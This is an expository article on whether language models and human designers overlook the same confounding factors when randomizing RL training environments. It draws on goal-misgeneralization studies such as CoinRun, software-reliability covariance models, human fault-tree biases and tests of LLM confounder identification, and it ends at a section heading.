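# Shared blind spots between language-model proposals and human designers

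## What is a shared blind spot, and why does it matter for training?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts by trial and error in an environment, usually a simulated one, and a training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Even with a correct reward, the agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal if some other feature of the environment accompanied success every time. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and the misleading feature is a confound. Designers guard against confounds by varying factors such as lighting, object positions and episode length during training, and they have begun to ask language models which factors to vary. This helps less if the model overlooks the same factors as the people who built the environment.

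### CoinRun

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of Sonic, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. The designers wanted to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen, so the game generates each level from a seed number, which makes the supply of new levels practically endless. They varied layout and difficulty widely but always left the coin at the end, where platform games usually put the goal.

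In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where a coin, worth a reward of 10, always lay at the right end next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random reachable spot and tested the agents. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward.

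In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because any agent that travels through a level will often run into the coin by accident. The gap of under four points may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues computed a similar baseline by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

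Goal misgeneralization differs from plain failure, such as an agent getting stuck in a corner. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new setting: the agent is pursuing some reward, or it is following a fixed rule with no goal. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if it scores badly and the goal-directed explanation makes its behaviour more probable. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add that the system must still be capable of the intended task.

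Identifying the confound took extra work even in this toy case, because the coin lay both at the far right and beside a wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had learned to go right. But the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. Training with the coin always in the same place had taught two parts of the same system different wrong goals.

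### Breaking the link, one factor at a time

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. If the coin is halfway along a level, an agent that runs past it earns nothing, so training can favour getting the coin over running to the end.

Thousands of different levels had not done this, because the coin was at the end of every one. Randomization breaks a correlation only if it varies the correlated features separately and widely enough. In a maze game from the same paper, the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese's position was varied within a region around that corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A confound can also be a ratio between objects, rather than an object or a location. In another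 game, agents earned reward for opening chests with keys, and training levels held twice as many chests as keys. When levels instead held twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

Sometimes a factor varies in training without anyone having chosen to vary it. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a small world where shields protected them from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved properly. The longer episodes happened to include stretches without monsters, although nobody had chosen to vary the number of monsters.

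The opposite case is more worrying because nobody had built the system to fail. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and its training environment sometimes included an expert bot that knew the order. The designers made the bot drop out at random so that the agent would learn to manage alone. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, accumulated penalties and did far worse than random play. The designers had thought about the bot as a factor, but they had varied its presence instead of its competence.

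Shah and colleagues call features that never change in training "fixed", and there are always many of them (one of their examples is the absence of a pandemic). Most are presumably harmless. A fixed feature does damage only if it coincides with the goal in training, stops coinciding with it later, and is easy for the learning algorithm to pick up. They don't say what fraction meet all these conditions, but they do name "anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity" as a core difficulty in diversifying the training data.

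Roboticists face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their remedy, domain randomization, is to train a robot's control policy in a simulator whose friction, masses or camera angles change from episode to episode, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of environments, one for each setting of its adjustable parameters, and prove bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for the real world. They assume that the real environment belongs to this set. If the real world differs from the simulator in something that no parameter controls, the bounds do not apply.

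Better search over the parameters does not remove this limit. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) trained two simulated walkers in one physics simulator, tested them in another, and used the test scores to adjust the randomization. This improved performance by 102% and 80% on average over an untuned default distribution. But for the simpler walker, the search could only adjust nine numbers (masses, damping and gravity) and could not add new ones.

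A more ambitious approach avoids naming factors at all. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an adversarial program keeps shifting the training distribution towards situations where the agent earns the least compared with what it could have earned. In CoinRun, that would mean levels with displaced coins. The method reduces goal misgeneralization, but the adversary can only pick situations that the human-written environment generator can produce.

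Current lists of factors to vary are short. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) randomized five (background, lighting, distracting objects, table height and camera position) and got the best results from varying all of them together. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which covers software agents that call tools, chose its factors by analogy with robotics, replacing sensor noise with noisy text, faulty motors with temporary interface errors, and clutter with irrelevant tools. This is a sensible way to begin, but a list made by analogy will tend to have the same gaps as the original. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) deals with visual shortcuts in robot control and lists factors it leaves out, including object layouts, the phrasing of instructions and the habits of the people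 who demonstrated the task, but such a list can only include factors that someone has already thought of.

### Where the language model comes in

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is an early case of a language model choosing what to randomize. It used GPT-4, which has long since been superseded. GPT-4 received a description of the task (a four-legged robot should run forward at 2 metres per second), a safety instruction and the simulator's code, and wrote a reward function. The researchers' software trained a first policy on that reward, then changed one physical parameter at a time and recorded the range over which the policy still worked. GPT-4 was given the ranges for thirteen parameters, which covered ground friction, bounciness, added mass, centre of mass, motor strength, two controller gains, four properties of the joints, random pushes and gravity. It then chose which parameters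 to randomize and how widely. The researchers sampled sixteen of these configurations and tested all the resulting policies on the real robot.

The choices were good ones. On average the robot ran at 1.66 metres per second, against 1.32 for the setup that human engineers had designed. Part of that gain could come from the reward function, so the fairer comparison keeps GPT-4's reward and changes only the randomization:

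| Randomization, with the same reward function | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's choices, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| Full width of every range on the list | 1.43 |
| Human engineers' choices | 1.35 |
| None | 1.21 |
| Random draws from the ranges | 0.98 |

Someone has to select what goes on the list of things to vary, because varying everything as much as possible would make the task harder to learn. The row for full width is relevant to this point.

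DrEureka did not test whether GPT-4 would propose a parameter beyond the thirteen it was given. People had written the simulator and decided what could change in it. Ma and colleagues did check whether the model had memorized the human engineers' published settings. When they withheld the ranges, the resulting policies mostly failed, so they concluded that it had not. But the prompt still named the parameters, so this check covered only the numbers. The thirteen parameters are also all physical quantities. Varying them mainly keeps a robot from stumbling in the real world and has little to do with which goal it learns. The experiment is therefore evidence that a language model can choose well from a list, but it offers hardly any evidence about coverage, the share of the important confounds that a list contains.

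Some newer systems keep the same division of labour. *AURA* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward, configuration and randomization files for training a robot, but the prompt instructs the model to preserve every entry of a baseline randomization file and lets it adjust the numbers. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model in training redesigns its own next environment, a grid on which several characters must reach their goals without colliding. It sets three quantities for each of eight map sizes: the share of training examples, the density of holes, and how often a character must wait for another. A small model trained this way gave valid answers on 51.67% of three-character tests, compared with 40.42% for the same model trained on a randomly sampled configuration. However, all of the training used two characters, while the tests used three, four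 or five. The number of characters plainly mattered, but it was not one of the quantities the model could set.

Other systems don't use a menu. In *Octax* (2025), a language model writes whole arcade games from descriptions and helps extend the descriptions. *PlayTrain* (2026) does something similar with JavaScript games, and one more prompt is typically enough to produce a variation. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,465 environments across 223 software applications from reusable parts for intent, rules, data and server.

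Without the fixed list, the model could in principle vary anything, but whatever it leaves unchanged takes a default value, and that default isn't written in any file a person could review. The checks in these systems test for other problems. PlayTrain's script confirms that a game runs and produces proper observations. Jiang and colleagues repair environments that give unreliable feedback, and one round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%. A version of CoinRun with the coin always at the end would pass both checks because it runs, is solvable, and gives the correct reward.

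### A formal definition

Suppose two proposers, A and B, each list the factors that might be confounds. A could be the human designer and B a language model. Let a(f) be the probability that A's list omits factor f, and b(f) the same for B. These are probabilities because the same person on another day, or the same model on another run, would write a somewhat different list. If the two work separately, both omit f with probability a(f) × b(f). Averaging over all the factors that matter gives

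$$\operatorname{mean}(ab) = \operatorname{mean}(a)\cdot\operatorname{mean}(b) + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)$$

The product of the means is the joint miss rate expected if A's and B's misses were independent overall. The covariance is the correction to that rate, and it is positive when A and B tend to miss the same factors. In that case they have a shared blind spot, which consists of the factors on which both miss rates are well above average.

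The formula comes from software reliability. Engineers of critical systems had hoped to gain safety by running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the gain would be smaller than hoped. They described each input by the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two separately written programs fail independently on any given input but not across all inputs, because some inputs are harder than others and a failure of the first program makes it more likely that the input was hard. When both programs come from the same pool of programmers, a and b are the same function and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that it is zero only if every input is equally hard (leaving aside inputs that never occur). The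 same argument applies unchanged to lists that omit factors, with the list in place of the program, a factor in place of the input and an omission in place of the failure.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the programs to come from different development methods, so a and b can differ and the covariance can be negative. If B tends to succeed where A tends to fail, the pair fails together less often than independence would predict. Popov and Littlewood (2004) derive both results in a few lines in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. They think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, but treat identical difficulty as the worst case.

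A small example shows how large the correction can be. Suppose two proposers each miss each of eight factors with probability 0.05 and each of two harder factors with probability 0.9. Each proposer's mean miss rate is (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.22, which looks acceptable. If we treat their misses as independent, the joint miss rate is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.048. The true rate is (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.164, more than three times as high. Adding the second proposer therefore cuts the share of missed factors by about a quarter, rather than the nearly four fifths expected under independence. Almost all the remaining misses are on the two hard factors.

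If B instead has trouble with two different factors and its mean miss rate stays at 0.22, four factors are hard for one proposer and easy for the other. The joint miss rate then falls to (4 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.05²) / 10, or about 0.02. B still misses as much on average, so the whole drop comes from the two proposers having trouble with different factors.

Agreement between the lists would be misleading. When both proposers find the same two factors hard, about 93% of what A names is also on B's list, and a designer might well take that as a sign that the lists are complete. When they find different factors hard, the overlap drops to about 74%, but the combined list misses far less.

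Applying these results to lists of factors requires caution. The results are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that a particular pair can do much better or worse. Popov and Littlewood call the original model conceptual because its quantities are so hard to estimate, even for software. They are harder still to estimate for factors. An engineer can run two programs on a million inputs and count the joint failures, which in experiments exceeded what independence predicts, but nobody has the full list of factors needed to count joint omissions. The formula also assumes that the proposers work separately. If the language model has seen the designer's first list or notes, omissions can depend on each other even for a single factor, and the equation needs a further term that could be positive or negative.

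B can be a second proposer or an auditor of the trained system, in which case b(f) is the probability that the audit never tests factor f. In either role, the sign of the covariance matters as much as B's own miss rate. For a person and a language model, there is some reason to expect it to be positive. Ma and colleagues chose a language model because such models have absorbed a great deal of human common sense about the physical world, and the human engineers had presumably relied on much the same common sense when they decided what should be adjustable in their simulator.

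## Why might a language model name the same factors as people?

Common sense helps designers, but people have trouble noticing what a list leaves out. A language model trained on human writing, and then on human ratings, could learn the same weakness from either. It could also know things that no single designer knows, or make mistakes that people don't.

### What people miss in a list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the classic experiments on incomplete lists in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to trace a failure back to its possible causes. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start. It had six branches listing specific causes and a seventh for all other problems. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the procedure in *Facts vs. Fears*. One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches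 removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who noticed the gaps should have moved the whole share of the missing branches into "all other problems". They moved very little of it:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
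|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The students put only about 16% of the missing share in the right place with the first pruned tree, and about 28% with the second. They spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a follow-up study, seeing a pruned tree also led people to judge starting failures less likely overall.

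The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5% under "all other problems", while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the experts almost as insensitive as lay people to what was missing. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to that category, though there were only 29 mechanics in all. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject showed less bias but still didn't fully correct for it.

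In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of causes they can't see (availability), they may file a missing cause under a vaguely named branch (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). They found that availability was the main explanation.

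These experiments measured only how people judge a list. A designer also has to write one, but must still judge when it is long enough, and the mechanics' answers suggest that experience only partly protects against stopping too soon.

### Fixation on an example

What designers have already seen can narrow their ideas, an effect researchers call design fixation. In 1991 Jansson and Smith asked student designers, working alone, for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some of the students received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws that went against the brief. According to Crilly and Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, these students tended to repeat key features of the picture, even when told to avoid them.

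Even people who teach design can fixate on an example. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (2010), Linsey, Tseng and colleagues asked engineering design educators and researchers at a workshop to invent a way to shell peanuts without electricity. One group got only the problem, another also got a poor example solution, and a third got the example along with materials meant to counter its influence, such as a list of other directions to consider. The example caused measurable fixation, which the participants only partly noticed, and the extra materials reduced it. It is less clear whether a plain warning helps. Linsey and colleagues cite one study in which instructions cancelled the effect of an example, and others in which asking people to avoid the example made no significant difference.

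Some of the evidence for fixation is weaker than it looks. Many experiments count ideas, and people who see an example usually produce fewer. Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues suspected that a detailed example encourages people to draw their own ideas in more detail, which takes longer. They reanalysed three experiments in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (2018), and two fitted this explanation. But it does not explain why people copy an example's flaws, and copying is the part of fixation that matters for confounds.

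Someone listing factors to vary has the existing environment as an example. Its settings file shows what can change, and everything else looks fixed. A language model that reads the code before making suggestions has seen the same example.

A model can also fixate on its own output. It generates text piece by piece, using everything so far as input, so the first few items on a list influence the later ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to human fixation and describes how a list of product ideas can keep repeating one structure, a sensor combined with feedback or analytics. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025), a participant asked ChatGPT for a pet area suited to working from home and kept getting suggestions that would suit an office chair. The researchers also found that 67.4% of the terms in ChatGPT's designs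 counted as novel, against 78.2% for designs that had won a Red Dot award. Prize winners are a demanding comparison, so the gap is weak evidence of how ChatGPT compares with an ordinary designer.

### Common text is easier to produce

In the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, mostly in text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this must leave traces even in tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks with exactly one correct answer, where how common the answer is in text should make no difference.

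GPT-4 was much more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. When reversing a sequence of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. For decoding a simple letter-shift cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%. GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare version. The probability of the input had a smaller effect.

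In 2024 the same researchers repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but it still did best when the task or the text was common.

Progress on ciphers may not carry over to lists of factors. A cipher has a right answer, which a model can reach by working step by step even if some other text would be more common. The question "what else might be confounded with the goal?" has no single right answer, so nothing in the task favors a rare factor over a common one. Robotics papers routinely mention lighting and camera position but seldom discuss whether a helper bot is competent, the factor Shah and colleagues' designers had left fixed.

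### Things people don't write down

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. Writers leave out what they expect their readers to know and dwell on the unusual. A paper about a robot arm might give the camera's position, but it probably won't mention that the table was level or that the same person reset the objects after every trial.

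The distortion can be large in newspapers. Slovic and colleagues describe a count of causes of death reported in two papers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. In separate studies, people judged accidents to be about as deadly as diseases. Even with true death rates held constant, people's estimates correlated with the number of deaths reported in the two papers, at 0.89 and 0.85. These correlations don't establish whether the papers shaped people's opinions or reflected them.

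The two papers also agreed closely with each other, as the numbers they reported across the causes of death had a correlation of 0.97. A reader who bought the second paper to fill the gaps in the first would have found mostly the same gaps. Two sources that follow the same habits can share a blind spot even if neither copies the other.

Reporting bias leads models to omit the same factors as designers, but for a different reason. A designer knows that the table is level but doesn't think of that as something that could vary. People like the designer see no reason to mention level tables, so a model's training text contains very little about them. Training on more of the same kind of text won't help much. But people do write about some obvious things once they have caused trouble. The coin at the end of each CoinRun level was an unremarkable detail until Langosco and colleagues moved it, and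 it is now a textbook example.

### Raters prefer typical answers

After the prediction phase, developers usually train a model further on human judgements. Raters score or compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this training favours typical answers because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. One of the psychological effects they cite is availability, which also led people to overlook the missing branches of the fault tree.

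For a given prompt, their model of the reward for an answer y amounts to

$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \log p(y) + \epsilon$$

Here U(y) is the real quality of the answer, and p(y) is its probability under the base model, meaning the model before this phase of training. This probability serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The weight raters give to typicality is α, and the last term, ε, is noise that depends only on the prompt.

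Training looks for a new model, with answer probabilities q(y), that earns a high average reward, but it penalises departures from the base model. For each prompt it maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket equals

$$-\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, the sum is then −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and a distribution proportional to the denominator. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the best q(y) is proportional to p(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

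Now substitute the first equation for R. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log p(y)), which is p(y) raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

The sharpening exponent γ = 1 + α/β is the power to which p(y) is raised. If raters don't care about typicality, α is zero, γ is 1, and only quality changes the probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so among equally good answers, the common ones gain probability and the rare ones lose it. The effect grows with α, and it shrinks as β grows because a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to where it started.

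Suppose a base model, prompted for one factor to vary, outputs lighting with probability 0.50, object position with 0.30, camera angle with 0.15 and the competence of a helper bot with 0.05. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so each probability is squared and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Lighting rises to about 0.68, while the bot's competence falls from one answer in 20 to roughly one in 146.

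The calculation treats the four answers as equally good. Raters could offset the sharpening by giving rarer factors higher scores. By the equation, keeping the base model's odds between two factors requires giving the rarer one a bonus of α times the logarithm of the ratio of the more common factor's probability to the rarer one's. But a rater reading a list of possible confounds usually can't tell which one will cause trouble, so the unusual factor that matters is unlikely to receive this bonus.

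To check whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. These estimates support a positive α, but they can't be put directly into the formula for γ because they depend on the rating scale and on probabilities averaged per token (a word or piece of a word), and because β varies between training runs.

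Later work also finds that this phase can narrow a model's output, but raters' taste may not be the only cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts where every option should have been equally likely. Models chose the same option in more than 94% of calls, which the paper attributes to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites one study that found variety was lost during preference training, and another that traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one model's later training data. The model could learn to repeat the story from those examples, even if raters had no bias towards it.

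*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this narrowing does not always occur. Depending on the model and dataset, output can be more varied than the human text it is supposed to match. Model families also differ in which stage of training reduces variety most. To counter the narrowing, Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities.

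Sharpening makes the base model's common answers even more common, but it doesn't introduce human blind spots itself. It increases the overlap with designers' blind spots only if those common answers are also the ones designers think of first. Reporting bias and how often factors appear in text are reasons to think they often are.

### Reasons to expect different gaps

A designer is trained in one or two fields, while a model is trained on text from hundreds, including robotics and psychology. Gaps in human imagination seem to follow the boundaries of disciplines. Linsey and colleagues cite work by Purcell and Gero suggesting that fixation depends on the designer's field and is more likely when the example uses principles familiar in that field. A roboticist might vary friction and never think about the helper bot, while a psychologist, who is used to worrying that subjects pick up cues from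 the experimenter, might think of the bot straight away.

If the model can use what it has read, it should often catch what a specialist misses, but it may have difficulty turning that knowledge into a list. McCoy and colleagues' results show that a model can succeed at a task in a common setting and fail at it in a rare one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows that a model can describe a spread of answers without producing one. A model that would recognise the helper bot as a problem may still not mention it when asked an open question about robotics.

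A model's errors may also differ from human ones. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested this on more than 20 models using a collider, a causal pattern in which two separate causes lead to the same effect. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. If the car won't start and the tank is empty, a flat battery becomes less likely, because the empty tank already accounts for the failure. This inference is called explaining away. If nobody has tried to start the car, knowing the state of the tank shouldn't change what someone believes about the battery. People tend to explain away too little and to let one cause affect their belief in the other when it shouldn't, an error known as a Markov violation.

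The human answers came from an earlier experiment with 48 undergraduates. The students read short stories about the weather, the economy or society in which two causes could each produce an effect, and answered eleven questions with probabilities from 0 to 100. Dettki and colleagues turned the same material into prompts. They asked for answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, replaced the meaningful names with random strings in some versions, and added irrelevant text in others. The stories gave no base rates, so no answer was uniquely correct, and the researchers instead examined the pattern of each person's or model's answers.

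Most models did not show the human pattern. The students' estimate for one cause was only about 10 points lower when the other cause was present than when it was absent. Nearly all the models showed a larger drop, meaning they explained away more strongly. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, though a minority made the human error of treating them as related. Irrelevant text made these Markov violations more common in the models, but they were still less common than in people.

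To see how much room each set of answers left for causes that the story didn't mention, the researchers fitted a simple model. In it, the effect fails to occur only if everything that could produce it fails. When both causes are present, the probability of that is

$$(1-b)(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$$

and a cause that is absent drops out of the product. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each cause, when present, produces the effect. The number b is the probability that the effect occurs without either of them, through something unmentioned. The researchers summarised each set of answers as the average strength minus b. A score of 1 means that the named causes always work and nothing else ever does. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash came close to 1. A few scored lower than the students when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

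Part of what looks like human error may come from this open-mindedness. Suppose each cause is present half the time. With strengths of 1 and no unmentioned causes, the correct amount of explaining away is 50 points. With strengths of 0.6 and unmentioned causes at b = 0.3, it is only about 15. Someone who suspects that other causes are at work should explain away less, as the students did. The Markov violations are harder to excuse, because the stories presented the causes as independent.

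These results are only partly encouraging for lists of confounds. A designer wants a second proposer whose errors differ from their own. But finding a confound means looking beyond the factors already under discussion, and most models did less of that than the students on this test. Dettki and colleagues point out that their prompts never said whether to consider unmentioned causes, and people and models may have interpreted that omission differently. Nobody had to name a missing cause, either. The students with the pruned fault trees also left some room for other problems, but far too little, so a general sense that something else could be involved doesn't guarantee a good list.

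### What each account predicts

If models inherit human gaps, the covariance between the two miss rates, a(f) and b(f), is positive. The factors that come first on a designer's list should also come first on the model's, and the model's additional suggestions should mostly be variations on familiar ones. The factors missing from both lists should be ones people rarely write about. If preference training has sharpened a model's output, it should overlap with designers more than its base model does. Showing the model the environment's code or the designer's draft should increase the overlap further.

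If a language model pools knowledge from many fields, its overlap with human designers should depend on which designers it is compared with. It should add many factors from other fields to a single roboticist's list, and the covariance could be close to zero or even negative. It should add much less to a list made by a panel of specialists from those fields. Factors missing from every field's literature should be missing from all of these lists.

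If models instead have biases of their own, their omissions should depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. A model would handle the factors mentioned in the prompt well but miss others, including some that an ordinary person would suspect. The model's list of factors could then overlap very little with a person's list and still be no better.

These predictions are easiest to tell apart in environments with known confounds, where researchers can check whether people and models miss the same ones. A famous case such as CoinRun is still a poor test, because any recent model's training data probably includes the answer.

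## How much do human and model lists overlap?

When a designer and a language model each list the possible confounds in the same environment, every factor that matters falls into one of four groups: both named it, only the designer did, only the model did, or neither did. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used the same scheme for hazards in engineered systems. They expected models to name well-documented hazards that an analyst forgets, and analysts to name hazards too new or too specific to one system to appear in a model's training text. Shared blind spots fall in the group that neither named, which is the hardest to study.

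### What a human list can measure

Most researchers start from a list that experts wrote and treat it as the truth. Let n_b be the number of factors that both named, n_p the number that only people named, n_m the number that only the model named, and n_0 the number that neither named. Two common scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_b}{n_b+n_p} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_b}{n_b+n_m}$$

Recall is the share of the experts' list that the model also named, and precision is the share of the model's list that the experts also named. Neither formula contains n_0. Precision also counts as a mistake anything that only the model named, even a factor the experts should have thought of.

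Without n_0, nobody can tell whether the misses are correlated. For a single pair of lists, the covariance between the two sets of misses works out as

$$\frac{n_b\,n_0 - n_p\,n_m}{N^2}$$

where N is the total across all four groups. Say the two lists share 12 factors, the designer alone names 6 and the model alone names 4. Recall is then 67% and precision 75%, whatever both lists left out. If they left out 2 factors, the covariance is zero. If they left out 10, it is about 0.09, and the designer and the model have a large shared blind spot. If they left out none, it is negative.

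A model can therefore score well against a human list and still have any kind of blind spot. Counting the items that both lists miss requires an answer key that comes from neither. Medical diagnosis has something like such a key, but the studies that most resemble a search for confounds do not.

### Confounders in an old heart trial

In medicine, a confounder is something that influences both who takes a treatment and how they fare, which makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that ran from 1965 to 1985, gave a placebo to some men who had survived a heart attack. The death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower among men who took it faithfully than among men who didn't. A placebo can hardly have caused that gap, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

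In 1980 the trial's researchers adjusted for the differences they thought relevant, but the gap shrank only to 9.4 points. Murray and Hernán later reduced it to 2.5 points by choosing variables more carefully and using better statistical methods. In 2024 Debertin and colleagues consulted experts, added variables such as depression, alcohol use and education, and dropped others that lacked evidence.

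Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, used these lists to test GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They asked about 172 variables one at a time, including 60 that were very unlikely to be confounders. Sometimes they asked directly whether a variable was a confounder. At other times they asked separately whether it was related to taking the medication and to dying, and counted it as a confounder if both answers were yes. The prompts described the situation without naming the trial.

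With the two-part question, Claude flagged 80–86% of the variables that experts had selected, but also 65–74% of the ones they had rejected. If half of all candidates were real confounders, a yes from Claude would raise the probability that a given variable is one from 50% to 52–57%. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found a similar bias towards yes in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, which compared models with a panel of surgeons. The models ranked items in roughly the surgeons' order but did not reliably separate the items the surgeons agreed on from the contested ones.

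When asked directly, the models recognised most of the 1980 list, but only GPT-4o flagged even half of the variables added in 2016. The models also flagged many variables that Debertin and colleagues had dropped, which Huntington-Klein and Murray found odd. Their appendix shows that all 19 dropped variables come from the 1980 list, which may explain the pattern. These variables include blood pressure, heart rate and cholesterol, which most people would associate with heart disease. The 2016 additions were repeat measurements, taken during the trial, of drugs and conditions that the original researchers had recorded at the start. Seeing why these later measurements matter requires thinking about how this particular trial unfolded.

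This is consistent with models favouring the conventional list, but the answers were too unstable to show whether they do. Reordering the answer options changed how GPT-4o classified 65.7% of the variables, and 16.3% switched between never and always being a confounder.

The trial's history also shows the risk of treating a human list as the truth. Anyone grading the 2016 list against the 1980 one would have marked the new items as errors. Huntington-Klein and Murray accept that a model could be right when it disagrees with the experts. The placebo group offers an unusual way to check, since a better list should bring the gap closer to zero, but they compared only the labels.

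All 172 variables came from people, so the models only had to judge them and had no chance to add one.

### Filling a gap in a causal graph

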